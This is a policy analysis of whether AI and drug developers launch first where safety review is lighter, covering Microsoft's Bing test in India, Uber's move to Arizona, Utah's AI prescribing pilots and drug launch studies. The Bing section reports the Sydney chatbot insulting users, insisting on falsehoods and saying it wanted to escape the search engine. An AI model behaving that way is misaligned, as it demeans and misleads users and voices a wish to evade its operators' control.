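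The newsletter AI Central reports that the White House responded to the first Mythos model by considering mandatory pre-release tests, which the economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared to drug approval. Several federal agencies wanted to use the model, even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use.

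Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to *Executive Insight* from the AI news site Artificial Intelligence Monitor. Fable automatically passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Partners who use Mythos get direct answers but must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can watch for misuse. Anthropic divided its customers by how much it trusted them and how closely it could monitor them. It gave the riskier version to the more closely supervised group, whereas a developer trying to escape scrutiny would give it to the less supervised one.

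Europe's later access still had consequences for safety. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 three months after the selected partners. Trusted access gives a head start only to defenders whom an American company selects and the American government permits. Some of the early partners may have been European companies, but for those three months ENISA could not use the model to look for weaknesses in European systems or examine what an attacker might do with it.

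GovAI found no European delays in early 2026, but its study covered only models that companies had released to the public, so it did not count waits for models that had not been publicly released. The study suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. These concerns can delay a model that complies with every European rule, and European regulators can do little to shorten the wait.

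## Have AI products been tested first where checks were lighter?

GovAI's figures leave out tests before an American launch and products that companies moved between American states. Three cases offer enough evidence to judge whether the developer was avoiding safety review. Microsoft tested a chatbot on people in India in 2022, months before Americans could use it. In 2016, Uber moved self-driving cars from California to Arizona after a dispute over permits. Since December 2025, Utah has let AI systems renew prescriptions under agreements that relax some of its medical rules.

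All three were trials, but they exposed people outside the company to an unfinished product. The table applies the test for evasive sequencing to each.

| Case | Would stricter review have stopped, delayed or changed it? | Did the developer choose the place because its review was weaker? | Did people there bear a risk that others escaped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in India | Probably, if press accounts are right | Unknown | Yes, for more than two months |
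| Uber in Arizona | Yes, California had stopped the same tests | Very likely | Yes |
| AI prescribing in Utah | Yes, the usual medical rules would have stopped it | Utah relaxed its rules but added checks of its own | Yes, under supervision |

### Microsoft's chatbot in India

Microsoft began testing a chat feature for its search engine, Bing, in India in late 2020, under the code name Sydney. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude after Gupta compared it with a robot called Sophia. According to the post, when Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, wrote that the replies resembled what American users saw three months later, though Fortune magazine could not confirm that they were authentic.

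More complaints followed. Futurism described an exchange dated 5 December in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still Twitter's chief executive and accused the user of spreading disinformation for saying that Elon Musk owned the company. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* mentions a second user, who had access from the second week of December to the first week of January and also reported dubious answers. One person asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. According to Semafor, the customer service representative who answered on the forum asked whether the post was about Bing at all.

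Microsoft launched the new Bing in early February 2023, at first for a limited number of users. Within days the chatbot, code-named Sydney, told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft responded by capping the length of conversations. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

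The Indian test revealed faults, and users described them in plain English on Microsoft's own website, yet the executive in charge said he knew nothing about them. Microsoft said that lessons from India had informed its work on the new Bing, but it seems to have learned less than it could have from the users who took the early risk.

### What the Deployment Safety Board was for

By the time Gupta complained, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to catch such problems by reviewing powerful new models before release. In a policy statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021, well before any law required such a review. A model that reached a capability threshold agreed by the two companies needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared documents for the board showing how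 they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including by having testers attack the model where appropriate. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

The board was a private arrangement between two companies, so a developer that ignored it would be breaking its own rules, not the law.

In a New York Times article published in June 2024 and reprinted by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely.

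Microsoft denied this. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board reviewed and approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave little weight to the allegation, which was the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the article and rested on what some employees believed.

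The New Yorker returned to the subject on 7 April 2026, in an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to a summary of their findings by the Indian outlet Madhyamam, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's own board, heard about it informally after a meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

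Madhyamam reports that, after the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. This reverses what Shaw said in 2024, and it is strong evidence that the test used GPT-4, because Microsoft had no obvious reason to admit this falsely. But the reported confirmation covers only which model Microsoft used. The claim that the test lacked clearance still rests on the New Yorker's sources and on what Kokotajlo was told.

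It is also unclear which model the Indian chatbot was using when it insulted Gupta. In 2023 Microsoft said the chatbot was based on "earlier models", and the chatbot may have run on more than one during the trial. Microsoft has said that OpenAI shared its next model with the company in the summer of 2022, so the chatbot could have been using GPT-4 by November.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian deployment as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

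### Would a review have changed the Indian test?

If Microsoft started the test without waiting for the board, waiting would probably have delayed it. IANS's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing because it would take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. That advice suggests the board might also have asked for changes.

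However, the February launch was reviewed, by Shaw's account, and the chatbot still told a journalist it was in love with him. Kokotajlo himself complained that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. So a review in 2022 might have delayed the Indian test by some weeks without changing the chatbot much.

### Why India?

Microsoft did not explain in its 2023 statements why it chose India. It could not originally have chosen India to escape the joint board's review, because it began testing there in late 2020 and the board's processes date from 2021.

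The board's review depended on what a model could do, so GPT-4 would have needed the same clearance for a trial in Ohio as for one in India. No American or EU law required approval for a search chatbot in 2022, so Microsoft had little legal review to avoid by testing abroad.

India also had ordinary attractions, such as a very large number of people who use the internet in English. A less innocent advantage was that the American press was unlikely to notice a bad conversation there. Gupta's complaint attracted little attention until Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data company Nomic, found it in February. Microsoft may have valued this, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

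The evidence for Indonesia is weaker. It comes from a post in which Schmidt wrote that Microsoft "seems" to have used the chatbot experimentally in both countries. Parakhin's remark about "several markets" is consistent with this, but he did not name the markets.

### Who bore the risk in India?

Indian users encountered the chatbot's faults more than two months before the February launch. The recorded harm was slight. The chatbot insulted users and gave false information, and at least one user was upset enough to report it. Americans later encountered similar faults, so they avoided the risk only for a time. Microsoft told the Americans that they were using a preview of something new, but Madhyamam reports that the Indian users did not know they were testing GPT-4. People who do not know they are in a test cannot decide whether to take part, which is also a common complaint about drug trials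 in poorer countries.

Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian tests at first, and argued that Microsoft's own principle of transparency required at least disclosure. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects more broadly to companies testing "in the wild", meaning on their customers, and argues that products should stay in the laboratory until they are safe. It also quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, who takes the opposite view: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab."

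Mehdi has a point, because ordinary users try things that testers do not think of. After Roose's conversation, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called such behaviour "impossible to discover in the lab". But users in India had already discovered it, and Microsoft could have learned of it before February by reading its own forum.

The case meets one part of the test and probably meets another, but the developer's motive is unknown. It is better evidence that a company can sidestep its own safety review than that the company went abroad to do so.

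### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber's motive is much easier to establish. In mid-December 2016 the company began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco, its second test city after Pittsburgh. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. Twenty other companies had one, but Uber refused to apply.

Uber argued that California's permit rule did not cover its cars. The state defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's "active physical control or monitoring", and Uber's cars needed constant monitoring. CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* notes that the company compared them to Teslas using Autopilot, which needed no such permit. In Pollman's terms, Uber first tried arbitrage between legal categories. *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016) points out that Uber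 still advertised the cars as self-driving.

The dispute lasted a week. On Wednesday 21 December the California Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying it had issued them by mistake because nothing marked the cars as test vehicles. It invited Uber to apply for a permit, but Uber said it did not plan to. The next morning the company loaded its cars onto trucks bound for Arizona. *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (Somerville and Sage, 2016) reports that self-driving cars there needed only the same registration as any other car.

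Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had spent those two days courting Uber on Twitter. In a statement, he said, "California may not want you, but we do," and called the matter one of economic development. A state has more to gain from hosting a test fleet than from getting a chatbot first, because the fleet needs local drivers, mechanics and garages.

Uber had reasons besides light regulation to like Arizona. CNNMoney reported that Uber already had a self-driving programme there and had worked with the University of Arizona on mapping since 2015. General Motors and Google's sister company Waymo were also testing cars in the state, even though GM and Google had accepted permits under California's stricter rules. Light regulation therefore cannot have been Arizona's only attraction.

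Those reasons explain why Uber had an Arizona programme, but not why it trucked its cars out of San Francisco on Thursday when they had still been driving there on Tuesday. Uber had chosen San Francisco and left only when California insisted on the permit. If Arizona had required the same permit, moving there would have gained Uber nothing in the dispute. This is about as clear as evidence of motive gets without a company's internal documents.

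California stopped Uber's cars because Uber would not go through the permit process. Galvan described the state as acting over safety concerns, but it had not examined the cars and found them dangerous. Uber might well have received a permit, perhaps after changing its plans, since California had already issued 20 to others.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

Fifteen months later, on the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test vehicles killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash and reconstructed it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

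The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 miles an hour on a lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.

The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the pedestrian. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene. That person was looking down at her phone, streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

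The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It then listed other contributing factors:

- Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.
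- The pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment.
- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

Uber had removed several protections. It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests without fully replacing them, and it had cut the crew from two people to one. The cars had cameras pointed at the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. Bruce Landsberg, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, noted that the operator had driven the same route 73 times without trouble, and that she glanced at her phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

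### Would California's rules have prevented it?

Arizona placed almost no requirements on companies that tested with a person in the car. A 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside the vehicle or elsewhere, be able to direct its movement if necessary. A new order on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement that they met some basic conditions. That requirement did not apply to Uber, which always had someone in the car.

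California's permit required a company to give its operators special training, test in controlled conditions before using public roads, and report crashes and the number of times the automated system disengaged. The operator had to be in control of the car or actively monitoring it. The department reviewed each application and could ask for more information.

These conditions relate to what went wrong in Tempe, but they might not have prevented it. Uber already prohibited operators from using phones while the car was moving, and the operator knew this. A state rule requiring her to pay attention would have added little unless someone had checked that she followed it. The California conditions that the NTSB lists do not include a second operator, so Uber could probably have dropped the second operator even with a California permit. The agency did not find that a permit would have prevented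 the crash. It noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules made testing safer, and that California's approach might not be the best.

California's count of disengagements shows how a rule can discourage caution. The NTSB cites the criticism that a developer might try to improve its figures by making the system slower to hand over control, which could keep the car driving in situations it can't handle. A developer whose system disengages at the first sign of trouble would look worse.

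Pennsylvania's later approach comes closer to addressing the failures in Tempe. The state had no guidance for such tests when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash. It published guidance in July 2018, and officials told investigators that the crash had strongly influenced the document. Companies that want to test above 25 miles an hour must put a second operator in the front or give a single operator enhanced training. The state also asks how they will deal with tired or inattentive operators. The scheme is voluntary, but all six companies testing there had applied by late 2019, and the state had asked each for more information before granting a permit.

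Uber resumed road tests in Pennsylvania in December 2018, with two operators in each car and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. In Tempe it had used one operator on a road with a speed limit of 45. The company had also set up a separate safety department and installed a system that sounded a chime when a driver looked away for several seconds. Uber did more than Pennsylvania asked, so public anger after a death may have changed the company more than the permit did.

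Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but did not change its rules, so in November 2019 any other developer could still test there as Uber had. Transport Topics quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the crash "was not only about an Uber's test-drive in Arizona". The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for a permit with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate the application before granting one. It also criticised the federal road safety regulator, which invited but did not require developers to submit an assessment of their own safety, and did not evaluate the assessments it received. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits in California.

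### How well does Uber fit the definition?

Uber's move meets all three parts of the test. California had stopped the cars, Uber moved them to a state that required no permit, and people in Arizona then shared the road with cars that were no longer driving in San Francisco. Unlike a chatbot's users, the pedestrian had not signed up to use the product, and nothing in Uber's dealings with its customers could have protected her.

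The link between the move and her death is weaker. Uber already had a programme in Arizona and might have been testing in Tempe by 2018 whatever happened in San Francisco. The decision to use a single operator also came after the move. An early test can expose people to a risk they would not otherwise have faced, even if the missing review did not cause a particular injury.

Few chatbot companies face a permit requirement like the one Uber avoided. Medicine is more tightly regulated, but Utah has offered AI companies a legal way to avoid some of the usual rules.

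### Utah's supervised exemptions

Utah offers companies a "regulatory mitigation agreement", a contract with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and any other state agency concerned. The state relaxes certain rules for a limited trial, and the company accepts conditions and monitoring. Regulators often call this a sandbox. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions two early agreements, one with ElizaChat for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and one with Dentacor for help diagnosing dental conditions.

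Prescribing was a bigger step because the law normally reserves it for licensed professionals. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, calls the first prescribing pilot, Doctronic's, "a significant departure" from how states usually control medical practice. Legion Health's pilot followed, and both had staged checks.

| Company | What the AI can do | Checks by physicians |
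|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, from December 2025 | Renew 190 common medications | The first 250 renewals in each drug class, then about 10% at random |
| Legion Health, April 2026 | Renew a limited set of psychiatric medications | Staged review |

Doctronic signed its agreement with Utah's AI office and licensing division in October 2025, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The pilot began in December, and the state announced it in January as a 12-month demonstration, KSL reported. According to TownLift's *Utah’s new health pilot puts AI in charge of some prescription refills* (2026), the system verifies that the patient is physically in Utah, retrieves the prescription history and asks screening questions. If the answers raise no concern, it sends the renewal straight to a pharmacy. It cannot renew painkillers,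 ADHD drugs or injectables.

According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a renewal costs the patient $4, and a physician must review and verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can act alone in that class.

The Legion Health pilot extended renewals to psychiatric drugs a patient already takes. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) stresses that the system can't diagnose anyone or start treatment.

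Doctronic is likewise authorized only to renew prescriptions, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles. This makes the task easier, because a renewal continues a decision a clinician has already made, whereas a new prescription requires a diagnosis.

### How much can the staged checks detect?

If one renewal in 100 contains a serious mistake and mistakes occur independently, there is an 8% chance that Doctronic's first 250 renewals in a drug class would contain none, so even physicians who recognise every mistake they see would find none. If only one renewal in 500 contains a serious mistake, the chance rises to 61%.

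The first stage would probably reveal a common fault but could easily miss a less common one, so the later sampling matters. The first stage also limits the damage, since a physician checks each of those 250 renewals. Once sampling begins, about nine in ten mistakes would not be individually reviewed, though a rising error rate should still show up in the samples.

Rarer harms are harder to catch. If one renewal in 10,000 led to a dangerous drug interaction, Doctronic could renew thousands of prescriptions without an incident. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. At that rate, the system and physicians would disagree in 100 of every 10,000 cases, but the figure does not show how many of those disagreements would have harmed anyone, or whether the physician or the system was right.

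The state will also judge the Doctronic pilot on timely refills, whether patients keep taking their drugs, access, satisfaction, safety outcomes, efficiency and cost, according to Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*. Most of these measure convenience and benefit, and a pilot could do well on them while a small number of patients came to harm. But the benefits belong in the assessment too, since a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets because no doctor is available also faces a medical risk.

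### Evasion or another form of review?

The companies almost certainly chose Utah partly for its rules, because they need the state's permission to do what they are doing. The usual rules for medical practice would require a licensed professional to make the decision. Patients in Utah also bear a risk that people elsewhere don't, since Doctronic uses a location check to limit the service to people in the state.

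Whether Utah's review is weaker depends on what it is compared with. Utah's exemption is less strict than a rule that only licensed people may prescribe, which would keep the AI from acting alone at all. But Utah also examines how well the AI prescribes, which such a rule doesn't require, and its officials set the test's limits and receive its results. A company trying to escape scrutiny would have little reason to let a physician check its first 250 renewals in every drug class.

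Uber moved its cars to avoid an application process, while Doctronic went through one to get its exemption. Utah's scheme is therefore better described as regulatory arbitrage that the regulator has invited and supervises than as a company choosing where to release first to evade review. The scheme resembles the two-stage policy in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues.

The main weakness is that the office wants to attract AI companies but also has to judge their products. Government Technology quotes Margaret Woolley Busse, the head of Utah's commerce department, as saying that the office creates "a supportive environment for companies like Doctronic AI" while putting residents' well-being first. Because the office has announced a national first, it may be slow to admit it if the project fails. Publishing the error rates, the physicians' disagreements and any injuries would let outsiders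 check its judgment.

Other states can wait for Utah's results without exposing their own patients, but this gives them a stake in how carefully Utah runs the trial. Quarles already sees questions for pharmacies and healthcare providers that operate across state lines. If another state later allows one of these systems because of Utah's trial, its patients will depend on checks that its own officials did not design. Results for renewals may also be of little use in judging a system that starts new treatments, even if the same company builds both.

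## Do drug companies launch first where safety review is weakest?

The trials in India, Arizona and Utah are too few to show what developers usually do. Drug launches provide a much longer record. Nearly every country requires approval before a company can sell a new drug, the company decides where to apply first, and market research firms have tracked launch dates for decades. The approval process is also slow and expensive and can end in refusal, so drug companies have more reason to avoid it than most AI developers have to avoid the duties they face.

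Weak safety review doesn't generally seem to attract early drug launches. Many countries with weak regulators are poor, and poor countries usually get new drugs last.

### Profit and the cost of entry

Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman (2016), in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, followed 642 new drugs in 76 countries from 1983 to 2002. In one of their examples, the cholesterol drug lovastatin went on sale in Egypt in 1999, twelve years after its approval in the United States. Gaps this long were common, and 45% of the drugs reached ten countries or fewer within a decade.

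In their model, a company with a finished drug decides separately whether to launch it in each country. Entering a country has a fixed cost, which includes any trials the regulator demands, a distribution network, visits to doctors, and negotiations with public or private insurers to cover the drug. The company then earns profits until its patent expires and cheap copies appear. It launches if the profit it expects over the remaining patent years at least equals the cost of entry. Research spending doesn't affect the decision, because the company has already spent that money.

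If entering a country costs $5 million and the drug would earn $1 million a year there, the company would profit from launching with eight years left on the patent but not with four (ignoring interest). A country that doesn't get a drug early may therefore never get it. The launch dates fit this, since a drug that had not yet reached a country became less likely to arrive as time passed.

Safety review is one part of the entry cost, and the study found large effects from things that have little to do with safety:

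- Strong price controls lengthened launch lags by about 25%. The estimate rose to more than 80% with instrumental variables, a method that isolates the effect of a policy by using outside factors (here, features of a country's politics) that influence the policy but should not affect launches in any other way.
- Long patents on the drug itself shortened lags by about 55% compared with no such patents. With more control variables the reduction was nearer a third, and with instrumental variables it was larger again.
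- A quarter of the drugs had reached the average high-income country after two years. In the average low-income country this took nine.

Among countries with the same average income, those with greater inequality got drugs sooner, probably because they had a wealthy minority who could pay.

More recent data show the same order. *Low- and middle-income countries experienced delays accessing new essential medicines, 1982–2024* (Wouters and Kuha, 2024) covers launches in 75 markets. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist (2024), the median wait after the first global launch was 2.7 years in high-income countries and 8.0 years in low-income ones. Health Policy Watch's *Pharmaceutical Industry's Medicine Access Efforts Stall in Poor Nations, Watchdog Finds* reports that companies have yet to register nearly half of essential medicines in the countries where disease is most widespread.

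One result from Cockburn and colleagues does resemble what we would see if companies launched first where they could avoid strict review. Drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved reached countries with weaker bureaucracies relatively quickly. In a country whose general bureaucratic quality was one standard deviation above average, these drugs arrived almost 50% later than in an average country, while FDA-approved drugs arrived about 3% later.

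But competent regulators would create this pattern by rejecting poor drugs, even if no company had planned its launches to avoid strict review. Companies also made only 19% of the possible launches of drugs without FDA approval within ten years, compared with 54% for FDA-approved drugs. A company with a weak drug seems more likely to have sold it in a few countries than to have sought out the most lenient regulators around the world.

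### Low prices that other countries copy

Drug companies do plan the order of their launches to avoid some regulations, particularly those on price. Many governments decide what to pay for a drug partly by looking at prices abroad (reference pricing). Within the EU, wholesalers can also buy a drug where it is cheap and resell it where it is expensive. A low price in one country can therefore reduce the company's income in others.

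For instance, a small country might offer €60 a pack for 50,000 packs a year, or €3 million a year. If a large country that buys a million packs a year then cuts its price by €5, the company loses €5 million a year there. The company would do better to stay out of the small country, or at least enter it last.

*The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (Danzon, Wang and Wang, 2005) studied 85 drugs in 25 countries in the 1990s. Of these, 73 launched in the United States, 66 in Germany, 64 in Britain and 26 in Portugal. Countries with lower expected prices or smaller markets generally got fewer drugs and waited longer for them.

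Danzon and colleagues' best evidence comes from 29 drugs, each authorised by a single decision for sale in every EU member state. Each drug therefore completed the same safety review on the same day throughout the EU, yet by the end of the study companies had launched 23 of them in Sweden, eight in Italy and five in Portugal. Market size can't explain the Italian figure, since Italy is much larger than Sweden. The researchers attribute the differences to negotiations over price and reimbursement.

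The sample is small, and one of the researchers worked for the drug company AstraZeneca, which would benefit from looser price controls. But other studies support the conclusion. *Reference Pricing as a Deterrent to Entry* (Maini and Pammolli, 2023) estimates that reference pricing delays drugs by up to a year in eight lower-income European countries. *Pharmaceutical Price Controls and Entry Strategies* (Kyle, 2007) found that companies avoided markets with price controls, and that companies that did enter one were less likely to launch the drug in other countries afterwards.

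In an earlier version of that paper, Kyle (2003) warned that differences in safety regulation might coincide with price controls and be the real cause of the delays. Evidence from the 29 centrally approved drugs largely resolves that concern for the EU, because all 29 had passed the same review. Kyle also found that most drugs enter only one country, usually the inventing company's home country, so a first launch at home needs no special explanation for drugs or for AI.

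Reference pricing therefore leads to a kind of regulatory arbitrage, but companies do it to protect their prices rather than to avoid safety review. They launch first in rich countries that pay well, many of which also have strict safety review.

### The American drug lag

Drug companies once launched late in the United States, where review was stricter. Congress passed the 1962 drug law after thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, caused thousands of birth defects. Even the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, a libertarian attack on slow drug approval, credits the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey with keeping thalidomide off the American market. Critics soon complained that, under the stricter law, new drugs were reaching Americans years after they reached Europeans.

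New drugs tended to reach Britain before the United States, a delay known as the drug lag. Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, compared the two countries over the previous decade to determine whether earlier access had helped or harmed British patients. Olson (2009), in *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches*, cites an estimate that Britain was still 27.7 months ahead between 1977 and 1987. For respiratory drugs, the difference was about five years.

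Companies may have gone to Britain to avoid American safety review, which would certainly have delayed their launches. It took about 31 months on average in the 1980s and early 1990s. Olson suggests that launching abroad first had advantages besides speed, since foreign sales could help pay for American approval and experience with ordinary patients could support the application. An AI developer might seek the same early income and information from an early launch.

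British patients bore some extra risk. A later paper, *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013), cites research by Abraham and Davis that found American regulation delayed or blocked some risky drugs that Britain allowed. However, Olson describes the two countries' regulation as comparable overall. Companies were launching in a rich country with a serious but faster regulator, and its speed may have attracted them more than any leniency.

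In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which required companies to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to act on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within twelve. By 1999–2001 the average review took about 17 months.

Companies became more likely to launch drugs first in the United States as review there became faster. Olson studied 318 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001. Of those submitted before the law, 27% were launched first in the United States, compared with 40% of those submitted in the law's first five years and 58% of those submitted after Congress renewed it in 1997. Because the launch order changed after the rules did, this is better evidence that companies avoid slow review than launch dates alone.

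Olson estimates that each month cut from the review made a drug about one percentage point more likely to launch first in the United States. By that estimate, faster review accounts for 14 points of a 31-point rise. Olson attributes much of the rest to other effects of the reforms, such as shorter clinical testing and a higher chance of approval. But the study measures these effects by counting the years since the law began, so its estimates could also reflect other changes, including the price freezes and cuts that many countries imposed in the 1990s.

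The sample also leaves out every drug that the FDA never approved, so it would exclude a company that launched abroad because it expected the FDA to refuse its drug. The study is therefore better evidence about companies avoiding a slow review than about companies avoiding one they would fail.

### Where companies apply first today

Drug companies now usually apply first to the FDA, which is among the strictest drug regulators in the world. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* (Papanicolas, Wouters, Sawaya and colleagues, 2026) tracked when companies submitted 241 drugs to five regulators. The drugs were all approved in the United States or the EU between 2014 and 2018.

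| Regulator | Share of drugs submitted there first | Median delay after first submission anywhere (months) | Median review time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 0 | 9.6 |
| European Union | 27% | 0.6 | 14.1 |
| Canada | 1% | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| Japan | 7% | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Australia | 0% | 18.5 | 11.6 |

Japan had the fastest review but received fewer than half of the drugs, typically more than nine months after the first regulator did. Companies applied much later in Australia than in the EU, even though Australia's review was faster. Nearly half of the Australian submission dates were missing, but the results were similar when the researchers estimated the missing dates. Brown University School of Public Health's *Timing is everything* (2026) presents the study as a challenge to the industry's argument that Americans get drugs sooner because their regulator works faster.

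Papanicolas and colleagues note that earlier comparisons, including work by Downing and colleagues, also found that review times were similar in the United States and Europe but that companies submitted drugs to the FDA earlier. This is compatible with Olson's results. Companies can be led to launch elsewhere first when a country's review takes a year or more longer than others, but when review times are close, the launch order depends on other factors.

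Price is probably a factor here too. Companies can set their own launch prices in the United States, whereas the other countries in the study assess how much a drug improves on existing treatments and use that assessment to negotiate its price. Companies brought drugs with moderate or high added benefit to Canada a median of 5.8 months after the first submission, compared with 14.8 months for drugs with little added benefit.

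One finding suggests that lighter evidence requirements also matter. The FDA's accelerated approval pathway lets it approve some drugs on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Among drugs that companies submitted to the FDA first, those on this pathway reached other regulators about seven months later than the rest. A strict regulator can therefore attract early applications by offering an easier route for certain products. The evidence is mixed, however, because the delay did not appear when the researchers included drugs submitted elsewhere first.

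### Are the first patients worse off?

Going first is still risky after a drug is approved, because doctors discover many rare side effects only once it is on sale. American trials typically involve 600 to 3,000 people. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that it would kill nobody in a trial of 3,000.

Countries that approve a drug later can learn from its use elsewhere. Olson's 2013 study of drugs approved between 1990 and 2004 found that the longer patients abroad had used a drug before its American approval, the fewer serious reactions it caused in the United States. Grabowski and Wang also found that serious reactions were more common with drugs that reached Americans with little delay.

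This seems to conflict with another of Olson's findings, that drugs launched first in the United States caused fewer serious reactions there than drugs launched first abroad. Olson suggests that a company's decision to start in the United States may signal a stronger application. If so, companies with weaker drugs tended to start elsewhere, as the earlier calculation would predict. The difference in reactions held for both novel and less novel drugs, so it wasn't just because companies launched familiar types of drug in the United States.

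Both of Olson's findings concern harm to Americans in the first two years after approval. They don't measure how many foreign patients suffered reactions before the United States approved a drug, or how many Americans became sicker because an effective drug arrived late.

### How far does this apply to AI?

Expected profit explains most of the order in which drug companies launch in different countries, and safety review is one of several entry costs. Review had its clearest effect when it was unusually slow in a very profitable market. Even then, companies mostly launched first in other rich countries, because a poor country with a weak regulator offers too little income to cover the cost of entering.

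That last barrier is much lower for a chatbot. Cockburn and colleagues observe that if entry costs were negligible, only differences in demand would determine how a product spread. An AI developer can offer a chatbot in another country without local trials or a distribution network, and its costs rise mainly as people use it. The developer would therefore normally launch in many countries at once, which is roughly what GovAI found for the EU and the UK.

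Low entry costs also make it cheaper to test an unfinished product in a poor country. A drug company would need substantial sales there, but an AI developer might be satisfied with what it learns from users who pay nothing. This may be why Microsoft ran its test in India, although its motive is unknown. Drug launches are a poor guide to such cases because they happen after companies have chosen where to run their trials.

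Driverless taxis are more like drugs than chatbots are, because a company entering a new city needs vehicles, depots and staff. AI medical products are also more like drugs, though many count as medical devices, which for years could enter Europe with less evidence than the United States required. Reference pricing has no obvious counterpart for chatbots, because governments seldom set what chatbots cost.

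The drug lag is most relevant to a country that is considering pre-market approval for AI. A drug typically reaches the market with about ten years of patent protection left, and the 31-month reviews of the 1980s lasted about a quarter as long. If an AI model stays competitive for only a year, a three-month review would also equal a quarter of its commercial life. A regulator that is fast by the standards of medicine could still give AI developers a strong reason to launch elsewhere first.

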